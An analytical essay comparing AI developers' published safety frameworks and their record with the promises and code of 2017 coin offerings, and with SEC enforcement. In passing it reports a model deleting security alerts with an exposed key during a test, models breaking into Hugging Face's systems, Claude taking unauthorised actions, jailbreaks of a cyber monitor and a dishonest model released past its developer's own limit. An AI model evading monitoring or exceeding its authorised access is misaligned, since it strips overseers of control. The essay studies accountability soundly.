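Suppose three developers keep their safeguards at 8 on a ten-point scale, and a fourth releases a comparable model with safeguards at 3. If all three careful developers had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the fourth. The condition about overall risk should prevent most of that drop if the careless developer has few users, since three popular models at 4 could do more harm than one obscure model at 3. But OpenAI judges the overall risk itself, and it doesn't say whether its public acknowledgement would come before the weaker safeguards take effect.

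OpenAI starts with a duty that it can relax if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic starts without a general duty to delay and takes one on if its rivals are either well behind or careful. Anthropic's duty applies once it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. If its rivals are well behind, the duty applies as soon as Anthropic is about to have such a model.

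| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those rivals' protection, delaying if necessary |
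| A close race in which one rival is careless, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other two and describes the race that worries people most, in which one careless competitor is enough to remove the duty. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but the table leaves this out because it is an intention rather than a duty.

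Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item based on a *Financial Times* report, reported on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. An outsider would want to know which part it activated, on what date, and which row of the table Anthropic now thinks it is in.

### Who can change the words

A developer can undo every other field by rewriting the text. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and log what changed. This is much better than the undisclosed power that some coin issuers kept to modify their tokens.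 But the trust cannot veto changes, and outsiders may have no time to object before a change takes effect.

OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for Californian and European law, that "we will update this FGF as our processes and regulatory requirements change". This makes a change in the company's processes a reason to change the framework, although one would normally expect a safety framework to control those processes.

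A developer can also change a duty by redefining a term, without editing the sentence that states the duty. Under Anthropic's February 2026 wording, a model crossed the threshold for automating AI research if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Under the July wording, models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed, probably because of automation. If AI tools were greatly speeding up research while something else slowed it down, so that the overall pace stayed the same, Anthropic would not count the second test as met. It explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress may well stay steady. That is a sensible way to define that danger, but the same threshold also determines when Anthropic must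 get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report and when most of its duties to delay apply. If Anthropic narrows the definition, it therefore postpones those duties too.

An amendment that follows a missed deadline deserves attention. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and extended the limit to six months. It said the shorter interval led to rushed testing, which is plausible. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the lapse, but someone who read only the new policy would not have known that the company had missed the old deadline.

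### Comparing versions and dating a change

Comparing versions requires saved copies. Anthropic keeps its old policies online and provides marked-up comparisons for several updates, but its policy page has no comparison for version 3.0, the biggest rewrite. Outside archives help when a developer overwrites a page. ConductAtlas (2026) keeps time-stamped versions of company policies. On 21 July, it recorded that OpenAI had replaced a single reference in its Frontier Governance Framework, without altering any duty. On 19 August, it recorded that OpenAI had reorganised its safety page and replaced the 2025 Preparedness Framework among the featured documents, though the framework itself did not change. Software that flags every edit will turn up many changes like these, so it is better to fill in the eight fields for each version and compare the answers.

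The next step is to put the changes on one timeline with test results and releases. In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company first concluded that Astra might be Critical on the night of 6 August. Twelve days later, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, its announcement linked to the April 2025 update. The model therefore seems to have reached the threshold before the new rules were ready. This broke no commitment, because OpenAI had only forecast the update, but the dates show that the old framework still applied when OpenAI had expected to have a new one.

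### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge

Anthropic's original pledge depended only on its own models and safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's early statement that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. By May 2025, Anthropic described its policy more bluntly, as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

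In version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic wrote of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Previously, Anthropic had to delay if its own safeguards were inadequate, but under the new policy the duty to delay also depended on what its rivals were doing.

Anthropic's main reason was that careless developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member defended more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase comes from the story of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing. The image is an odd one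 to use against binding commitments, since Odysseus rightly expected to be tempted. The board member's point holds only if the danger comes from being unable to change course.

Anthropic also acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". Changing a rule before it applies is more honest than waiting and then breaking it, but Anthropic gave up the pledge without finding out whether a pause would have led its rivals to follow.

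The timing doesn't settle the matter either. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but that this was getting harder to show. Under the old policy, crossing the threshold would have required the company to argue that it had dealt with the most immediate risks of a model pursuing its own goals. A company would have acted at about this time whether it wanted workable rules before the threshold mattered or wanted to escape the old ones.

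In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some now regard all such commitments by AI developers as worthless, thezvi adds, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot.

The dispute grew in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports on a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The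 organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The number shows how widely people distrust the company, but it is not evidence that Anthropic broke a particular rule.

Anthropic says it always intended the policy to be a living document, and it published the change openly. On that reading, it used a power it had already disclosed. But outsiders valued the pledge because they expected it to hold even when keeping it hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it because keeping it when other developers did not might hurt the company too much. The critics are right that the old wording offered less assurance than it appeared to.

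Anthropic has since paused some training anyway, after its models took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams until they met set security criteria. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also announced the 14-day wait and a six-week delay to one run of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model.

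Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives rough estimates of the delay from the last two. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, estimates that full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over that research. It estimates that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, finds the 14 days almost laughably inadequate.

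These pauses are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up speed for safety, and are probably better evidence about the company than the wording of its policy. But an outsider could not have predicted the pauses from the policy, and cannot use it to tell when they should end.

### Promises that turn out to be wrong

Developers have a good argument against making precise promises early, since they don't yet know enough to make the right ones. Anthropic's first policy required tests with a sixfold margin, so that they would give warning well before a model became dangerous. Nobody could make such predictions confidently, and Anthropic replaced the requirement. It had also planned to impose stronger safeguards on any model that reached an early threshold for copying itself and surviving without human help, but later concluded that models at that level did not need them. OpenAI similarly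 considers its original framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

These cases show that developers need to be able to correct their technical rules, but not that they should be able to do so without warning. A company that cannot say which test will be right in two years can still say who will choose the test, how much notice it will give and which rules apply in the meantime. It could promise, for example, to publish any plan to weaken a safeguard 60 days in advance, with its reasons, and to keep the old rule for models already in training. It could tighten a rule immediately, since delay would only add to the danger.

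Under such a promise, a developer might have to spend two months following a rule it knew to be useless while rivals carried on. Giving notice would not prevent a company from weakening its policy, but it would stop the company from changing a threshold after seeing a test result it didn't like, and it would give customers and regulators time to respond.

OpenAI has made a promise that can be partly checked. In September 2026, it published early guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks developers should need before continuing the most advanced training runs, and said it was working on a framework to codify them. Outsiders could still ask when OpenAI will publish a draft, and which rules apply to the models it trains before then.

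## Comparing the promise with the record

After working out what a developer promised, an outsider must find out what the developer did. A token seller's code was public, but outsiders who audit AI developers rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves.

### Fifty white papers and their code

Cohney and colleagues studied the fifty ICOs that raised the most money in 2017, about $2.6 billion in total. They read the white papers, sale agreements, blog posts and websites, and then the smart contracts, as a skilled investor with limited time might have done. They left out one large project, Sonm, because they could not get its original white paper.

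The researchers looked for three promises that code can enforce. Promoters promised to limit the number of tokens, to "burn" (permanently destroy) some tokens so that the rest became scarcer, and to make founders and other insiders wait before selling, so that they could not cash in and abandon the project. The researchers could check these promises for 45 projects. Filecoin had not released any code yet, and the researchers could not read the relevant code of four others.

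| Promise | Projects that made it | In the code | Not in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited supply | 40 of 45 | 29 | 11 |
| Burning tokens | 19 of 45 | 12 | 7 |
| Delayed sales by insiders | 36 of 45 | 11 | 25 |

Promoters usually wrote the limit on supply into their code. But more than two thirds of those who promised to delay insiders' sales, the promise that most directly restrained the founders, did not write that delay into the code.

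Monetha told buyers that its smart contract would automatically lock the team's tokens for 12 months and burn any unsold tokens, and its code did both. Civic set aside 330 million tokens for itself and promised to unlock a third of them after each of the next three years. That promise was precise, but Cohney and colleagues, who quote it in their appendix, found no code to enforce it.

The researchers also found that 11 of the 50 projects had not released even a trial version or demonstration by January 2019.

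### The power to change the rules

A developer can write a smart contract whose rules can be changed, even though buyers might expect them to stay fixed. The developer splits the program into a main contract and a second contract that contains the rules. The main contract holds the second one's address, and when the owner replaces that address, the tokens start to follow new rules.

Cohney and colleagues found that someone could modify the tokens in this or a similar way at 12 of the 50 projects. Only four of the 12 had told buyers this. Three other projects had told buyers that their tokens could change, although the code gave nobody that power.

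Polybius, which planned to set up an online bank, was one of the four that disclosed the power. Its terms of sale mentioned a change to the contract that would let token holders vote, after which the team could make further changes with two thirds of the votes. The code went much further, letting the owner propose a replacement contract and put it into effect three days later for every holder who had not opted out, including those who missed the announcement.

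Polybius had also promised that its smart contract would pay token holders a fifth of the company's distributable profits. The contract's public code relied on a second contract available only as bytecode, the low-level instructions that the Ethereum network runs. An investor would have had to hire an expert to work out what those instructions did, and the researchers did not attempt it. The team eventually released a different project from the one in its white paper and blamed a European regulation that had come out years before the sale.

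The audit still counts Polybius as having disclosed its power to modify the tokens, because each question allowed only a yes or no answer. Kin, a token from the company Kik, benefited in the same way. Its code delayed the release of Kik's own 30% of the tokens, as promised. The researchers found none of the detailed schedule that the white paper promised for the foundation's 60%, but they still recorded the promise of delay as coded. An auditor who uses yes-or-no questions therefore needs to ask about each part of a promise separately, to avoid recording a partly kept promise as fully kept.

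### Scoring the gap

Cohney and colleagues combined their findings into a score from zero to four for each of 49 projects. A project got one point for each of the three promises it had made but not coded, and one for an undisclosed power to modify the tokens.

| Gaps between promise and code | Projects |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 |

Of the 49 projects, 35 had at least one gap: 19 had one, 12 had two, 3 had three, and one, Monaco, had all four. The average across all 49 was about 1.1 gaps per project.

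This audit contains a small error, which shows that audits need checking too. The scores above add up to 56 gaps, but the separate counts for supply, burning, insider sales and modification add up to 51. Rescoring each project from the researchers' appendix gives 48 projects, of which 15 had no gaps, 19 had one, 11 had two, 2 had three and 1 had four. These gaps add up to 51, and the average is still about 1.1. Readers could find the error only because the researchers published their answers for every project.

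A project could get a low score while offering buyers little protection. Of the 15 projects for which the appendix lists no gaps, five, including Chainlink and Loopring, had promised a limit on supply but neither of the other two protections. A project that promised nothing would have scored zero, the best possible score. The same problem arises with AI developers, since a company without a safety framework cannot break one. Any score for how well a company keeps its promises therefore needs to appear next to a measure of how much it promised.

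Buyers had to trust the teams to keep the 25 promises that were missing from the code, but those promises were not necessarily broken. Most promoters had not said that they would enforce their promises with code, and a founder can keep a promise not to sell by simply not selling. Storj, a storage project, apparently locked up its insiders' tokens in a separate contract, but it moved them there by hand, so the researchers counted the promise as uncoded. The Basic Attention Token project also used a separate contract, but it had moved the tokens before the sale, and the researchers counted that promise as coded. Its founder, Brendan Eich, told them that the team wanted its contracts to be as simple as possible after seeing other projects get into trouble with complicated ones.

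Buyers don't seem to have minded when promises were missing from the code. Robert Bartlett, a law professor, tracked the prices of the fifty projects' tokens for the researchers. Tokens whose promoters had promised to delay insiders' sales did better than those without such a promise, but writing the promise into the code made no clear difference. The results for promises to limit supply were similar. Rating websites gave buyers little help, as only one of the five most popular in English published anything about the quality of the code.

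The sample is small and the tokens' prices closely followed Bitcoin's, so this is weak evidence about any one feature. Large investors may also have had private agreements that made the code less important to them. Still, if a written promise raised the price as much as an enforceable one, promoters had little financial reason to offer the enforceable one.

### The White House commitments

None of the AI companies' promises to the White House were written into code. Eight more companies joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had published by the end of 2024.

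The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the wording of the commitments themselves. For the commitment to protect model weights, for example, they asked whether the company had security practices for the weights, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to staff who needed it. A company got a point for each question if its own publications showed that it had done what it promised. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis.

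The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers. Membership probably raised their scores directly, since two of the questions were about having a forum for sharing safety information.

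Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But a zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and that they may have good reasons not to describe their security. Some of the 16 largely do not develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect. Even if every published statement was true, the real figure for weight security could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

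The scores can also be too generous, because a company could earn a point with its own account of its actions. Some questions were easy to pass. One asked whether the company advances AI safety research, and a developer could meet that standard with very little research. Nobody knows how much of this work the companies would have done without signing a commitment.

Wang and colleagues defend how they score silence on the grounds that the commitments were public and the companies say they support transparency. One advantage of their approach is that a company cannot improve its score by hiding information. But a reader who wants to know whether a company kept its word needs to see "no evidence" separated from "evidence that it didn't". A third label could mark the points that rest only on the company's word. The study recommends that future commitments state what evidence would show that a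 company had kept them and require the company to report, perhaps after six months.

### Promises and releases in 2026

More recent reviews examine the companies' safety frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* compares particular promises with particular releases, whereas the Future of Life Institute grades whole companies. The article draws on work by The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them.

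In the simplest case, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time.

Because the rule named a test and a number, there was little room to dispute the result, and the dispute was instead about which models the rule covered. To settle it, a checker would need the August text as it stood on the day of the release. An exemption for coding models would be a good answer only if that text already contained it, because otherwise xAI could have thought of it after seeing the score. The 49% could reflect a real improvement in honesty, or xAI may have adjusted the model until it passed, so a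 checker could ask how many versions xAI tested.

Google's promise was vaguer. Its framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, which Gallagher takes as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

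Such a jump in the score is very likely a material increase in performance. It is less clear whether Google broke its promise, because it had promised to carry out evaluations and said that it had done some. During that week, outsiders had no published result. The inference about the underlying model is reasonable, but only Google could confirm it.

These cases can't show how often AI companies keep their promises, because The Midas Project looks for violations and a release that followed the rules would not have made the article. The Midas Project is also a party to one of the disputes, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Each case has to be judged on its own evidence, and the GPT-5.3-Codex case has an unusual amount.

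### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a table that lists risks in one column and the safeguards they require in another. If a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The safeguards column attaches no other condition. Misalignment here means a model working against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or evading monitoring.

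The risks column describes how a model might get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. The dispute is whether these words limit the duty in the next column.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model was at the High level. Because OpenAI could not rule this out, it treated the model as High, "activating the associated safeguards".

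Much further into the same document, OpenAI describes monitoring the model's use inside the company after the fact, which could not prevent harm as it happened. OpenAI acknowledges that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the formal document showing that its protections are good enough. In a note, it adds that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy.

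The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore a new California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. OpenAI said that the model had completed its full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that its internal experts had confirmed this finding. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked such autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not think the rule was unclear. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm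 nor deny that it was investigating.

The critics have the better case on the wording. The duty itself contains no condition about autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, listed safeguards against misalignment among the consequences of High cyber capability ten months before the dispute arose. Another table in the framework also appears to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High capability, so the cybersecurity rule would add little if it covered only such models.

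OpenAI's reading has some basis. The safeguards are meant to address a particular risk, and a model that cannot work alone for long is less likely to pose it. Even the April 2025 commentary qualified its reading with "probably". But OpenAI wrote the rule itself and then found it ambiguous when it mattered, so it has a weak claim to the benefit of the doubt.

If the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI's own account of its monitoring provides most of the evidence needed to show that it fell short of its promise. The critics would still have to show that the internal use was "large-scale", but OpenAI did not base its defence on that point. If OpenAI is right about the wording, whether it fell short depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the system card contains evidence for and against that.

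| Suggests that it lacked long-range autonomy | Suggests that it may have had it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's proxy tests and internal experts found none | OpenAI says that it has no robust test for it |
| It solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, a security company | It solved 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks; the previous Codex model solved 53% |
| It failed OpenAI's hardest exercises in evading defences | A US government testing centre saw it make progress over tens of hours |

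OpenAI itself took the network attacks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise the model set off security alerts, found a key that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake, and used it to delete the alerts. Safeguards against misalignment are meant to address this kind of behaviour, though the incident does not show that the model could work alone for days.

OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but it relied on proxy tests to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not properly measure. This may be justified, since OpenAI had some evidence against autonomy. But if it had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading. An outsider could ask which proxy results would have counted as long-range autonomy,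 and whether OpenAI decided that before seeing them.

The argument returned in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, reportedly operating on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, told Fortune that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, so it does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. But it suggests that OpenAI could no longer rely on the same condition to go without the safeguards for its newer models.

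OpenAI had said in February that it would clarify its meaning in future versions of the framework. It was still rewriting the framework in August, so the wording it considered ambiguous had stayed in place for six months. During that time, the company released at least one more powerful model.

### Why a system card is weaker evidence than code

The dispute would have been much shorter if it had concerned a token, because anyone could have checked whether the smart contract contained a lock. A system card is closer to a second white paper than to a smart contract, because it only describes tests and safeguards that outsiders mostly cannot see.

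Some of the evidence is missing for good reasons. OpenAI calls its published account of the cyber safeguards a summary of an internal report, which also contained details that could help attackers. But readers cannot tell how much of the omitted material would help attackers and how much would embarrass the company. The disputed safeguards are especially hard to check because they apply when OpenAI's own staff use the model.

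Test results also depend heavily on the testing method. On OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 80% of the scenarios, while the older GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 47%. When Irregular set its own network attack challenges, the older model succeeded every time and GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 86% of the time. Irregular's challenges differed from OpenAI's, and it ran the two models with different supporting software. Both results could be correct, but if a developer published only one, its choice would strongly affect whether readers thought the new model was more dangerous.

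The people running the tests may also want a particular result. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. But outsiders cannot check that from the published result alone, because a finding that a model is below a threshold looks the same whether or not pressure influenced it.

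System cards are still worth reading, especially for facts that the developer would have preferred not to report. OpenAI discloses that people it had asked to attack its cyber monitoring system found six universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably got past it for a range of forbidden requests. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. A company has little reason to invent such findings, so they are more credible than its conclusion that the remaining risk was "sufficiently minimized". However, OpenAI's own testers finished before GPT-5.3-Codex was ready, so they worked with earlier models. OpenAI expected this to make little difference to the results.

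The Midas Project's complaint relied on an admission of the same kind. When OpenAI updated the framework, it confirmed its promise to publish its findings with each frontier release, but it decides how much detail to include. If it had left out the paragraph about the limits of its monitoring, its critics would have had much less evidence. Developers will learn to write shorter system cards if reviewers criticise only what the cards admit. Someone comparing several companies should therefore list what each one left out as well as what it got wrong, and ask the less open companies the questions that the more open ones have already answered.

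## What regulators did about coin offerings, and what it achieved

Unlike readers of white papers, regulators could stop a sale, order a refund or fine the seller. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of investments, mostly charged token sellers with selling without registration. It could prove that from the sale itself, so in the best-known US cases regulators did not have to show that a white paper was false.

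### The Howey test and the DAO report

Anyone who offers or sells a security in the United States must either register the offer with the SEC or meet the conditions of an exemption, as Farrell Fritz's *SEC Provides Initial Coin Offering Guidance* explains. To register, a seller files a detailed public account of its business, finances and risks. Securities include shares, bonds and any "investment contract", a term the Supreme Court defined in a 1946 case about the W. J. Howey Company. The company sold strips of a Florida orange grove along with a contract to tend the trees. Many of the buyers were hotel guests who knew nothing about farming and wanted a share of the profits. The Court held that the company had sold them securities, even though they had bought land.

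WilmerHale's *SEC Confirms Certain ICOs Are Securities Offerings; Regulators Renew Focus on Cryptocurrencies* lists the four parts of the resulting Howey test. Buyers must have invested money or something else of value, in a common enterprise, with a reasonable expectation of profit, and the profit must come from the efforts of others. Someone who buys a vending machine token to get a Coke doesn't expect a profit, so the purchase fails the third part. Buying a thousand tokens because the company has promised to build more machines, which should push up the price, probably meets all four.

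The SEC first applied the test to a token in its report on the DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. Token holders would vote on which projects to fund and would share the returns. The DAO raised about $150 million in May 2016, according to JD Supra's *SEC Report Asserts Cryptocurrency Tokens Are Securities Under US Law*. A hacker then diverted part of the money. Token holders recovered their investments without a regulator's help. A majority of the Ethereum network agreed to change the system to restore them, according to Katten's *SEC Warns That Digital Tokens May Be Securities*.

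On 25 July 2017 the SEC (2017) issued a report concluding that DAO tokens were securities. It brought no charges, but meant the report as a warning to other sellers. Some sellers responded by turning away American buyers, but the report didn't stop the boom. Of the $24 billion that ICOs raised in 2017 and the first half of 2018, nearly three quarters came in 2018.

### Stopping a sale on its second day

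Munchee, a Californian company with an iPhone app for reviewing restaurant meals, hoped to raise $15 million to improve the app and build a market around it. Pryor Cashman's *A Case of the Munchees* reports that the company began selling tokens on about 31 October 2017 and stopped on 1 November, after SEC staff contacted it. By then about 40 people had paid roughly $60,000, and Munchee returned all of it without issuing any tokens. Winston & Strawn's *SEC Tosses Two More Coin Offerings* explains that the SEC imposed no penalty because the company had cooperated and acted promptly.

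The SEC's case depended on how Munchee had sold the tokens. Kimpel and Moss (2017) report in *Company Ends Initial Coin Offering after SEC Finds Securities Violations* that the company and others promoting the sale had told investors to expect the tokens to gain value as Munchee improved the app. Munchee had also said it would support a market where buyers could resell the tokens. Those statements were enough to make the tokens securities under Howey, whether or not Munchee would have improved the app.

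Buyers did better here than in any of the larger cases, largely because Munchee had not had time to spend their money.

### Registration and refunds at Airfox and Paragon

Airfox and Paragon had finished their sales before the SEC acted. Shearman & Sterling's *ICO Issuers Settle With The SEC Over Unregistered Coin Offerings* reports that Airfox sold 1.06 billion tokens to more than 2,500 investors for about $15 million. Paragon raised $12 million, according to CoinDesk's *SEC Settles Securities Registration Charges Against 2 ICO Startups* (2018). Both companies settled with the SEC on 16 November 2018, and each agreed to pay a $250,000 penalty, register its tokens, file regular reports and offer buyers their money back. The SEC (2018) described these as its first cases to impose civil penalties on ICO sellers solely for failing to register. Proskauer's *Airfox and Paragon Settle with SEC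 for Unregistered ICOs* notes that the SEC alleged no fraud or misrepresentation.

The refunds followed from a section of the Securities Act of 1933 that lets buyers of an unregistered security undo the purchase, a remedy called rescission. Buyers don't have to prove that the seller misled them, but they normally have only a year to sue. Under the process the SEC negotiated, as described by Gibson Dunn (2018), the companies would send out claim forms, and buyers who returned their tokens would get back the price they paid, plus interest. Buyers who had already sold their tokens could claim damages. Buyers had three months to apply, and the companies had to report to the SEC on how they handled the claims, according to Steptoe's *A Thanksgiving Feast*.

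This remedy was generous in principle, since it would have put buyers back where they started after a year in which most tokens had crashed, but it depended on the companies still having the money. The Block's *After SEC settlements, 3 firms have missed deadlines to repay investors* reports that both missed their original repayment deadline. At the end of 2018, Airfox had about $6.6 million in current assets (cash and things it could soon turn into cash). If every buyer had claimed, that would have covered at most 44 cents of each dollar raised, before interest and before the company paid anyone else.

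The third company in the report, Gladius, agreed to register its tokens by May 2019 and then received an extension until November, when it shut down.

Gibson Dunn quotes an SEC official who suggested the Airfox and Paragon terms as a "model" for other companies that had sold tokens. They were a reasonable model for a company that still had cash, but a start-up that had spent the proceeds on development, or had kept them in Ether while the price fell, could comply only by raising new money.

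### Blocking Telegram's launch

The messaging company Telegram raised $1.7 billion in early 2018 from 171 large investors around the world. In return, it promised to build a new blockchain and deliver a token called the Gram by 31 October 2019. Telegram relied on an exemption from registration for private sales to wealthy investors. On 11 October 2019 the SEC asked a federal court in New York to stop the launch. It argued that the investors would immediately resell their Grams to the public, and that the private sale was therefore only the first stage of an unregistered public one.

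In March 2020 Judge Kevin Castel found that the SEC would probably win and barred Telegram from delivering the tokens. Telegram gave up the project in May. The next month it agreed to return more than $1.2 billion to investors and pay an $18.5 million penalty.

Telegram's investors got back about 72% of what they had paid, far more than buyers recovered in most other large cases. The SEC acted before the tokens reached the public, and Telegram had a successful business apart from the token. But the refund went to wealthy investors who had known they were taking a risk. For the ordinary buyers the SEC wanted to protect, any benefit came from being unable to buy the tokens. Nobody can say how that purchase would have turned out, though by most accounts the blockchain was almost ready.

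### Penalties without refunds

Kik, the messaging company behind the Kin token, raised about $100 million in September 2017. The SEC sued Kik in June 2019 for selling the tokens without registration. Kik contested the suit, arguing that people would buy Kin to use in its app and that the law was too vague to apply. In September 2020 Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled for the SEC without a trial, because the two sides agreed on most of the facts and Kik's public statements had encouraged buyers to expect a profit. Kik paid $5 million and, for three years, had to notify the SEC before selling more tokens. The judgment did not require Kik to refund buyers.

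Block.one ran the largest ICO, raising about $4.1 billion over nearly a year to June 2018. In September 2019 it agreed to pay $24 million, about 0.6% of the proceeds, to settle the SEC's case that the sale was unlawful because it had not been registered. The settlement again required no refunds, so the company kept the rest. Comparing the penalty with the total raised is slightly unfair to the SEC, since only part of the money came from Americans and Block.one had released the software it promised.

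Penalties of this size could not have deterred anyone who expected a successful sale. Even a seller certain to be caught and fined like Block.one would have gone ahead. Kik's penalty was larger, at 5% of the money it raised, and the lawsuit cost it a great deal in legal fees and lost business. But a founder deciding whether to register would still have compared a modest fine with a very large sum.

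### Fraud at Centra Tech

Centra Tech sold tokens in 2017 for a debit card that would let people spend cryptocurrency in ordinary shops. It falsely told buyers that it had partnerships with Visa and Mastercard, and it invented a chief executive, Michael Edwards, with a Harvard degree.

In April 2018, the SEC charged two of the founders with fraud as well as selling without registration, and federal prosecutors brought criminal charges. Prosecutors said the company had raised more than $25 million. Three founders pleaded guilty, and in 2021 a judge sentenced one of them, Sohrab Sharma, to eight years in prison. The government had seized 100,000 Ether from the company and sold it for about $33.4 million, which it said could go to compensating victims. Buyers had a good chance of recovering money because the authorities had found the Ether before the founders could spend it.

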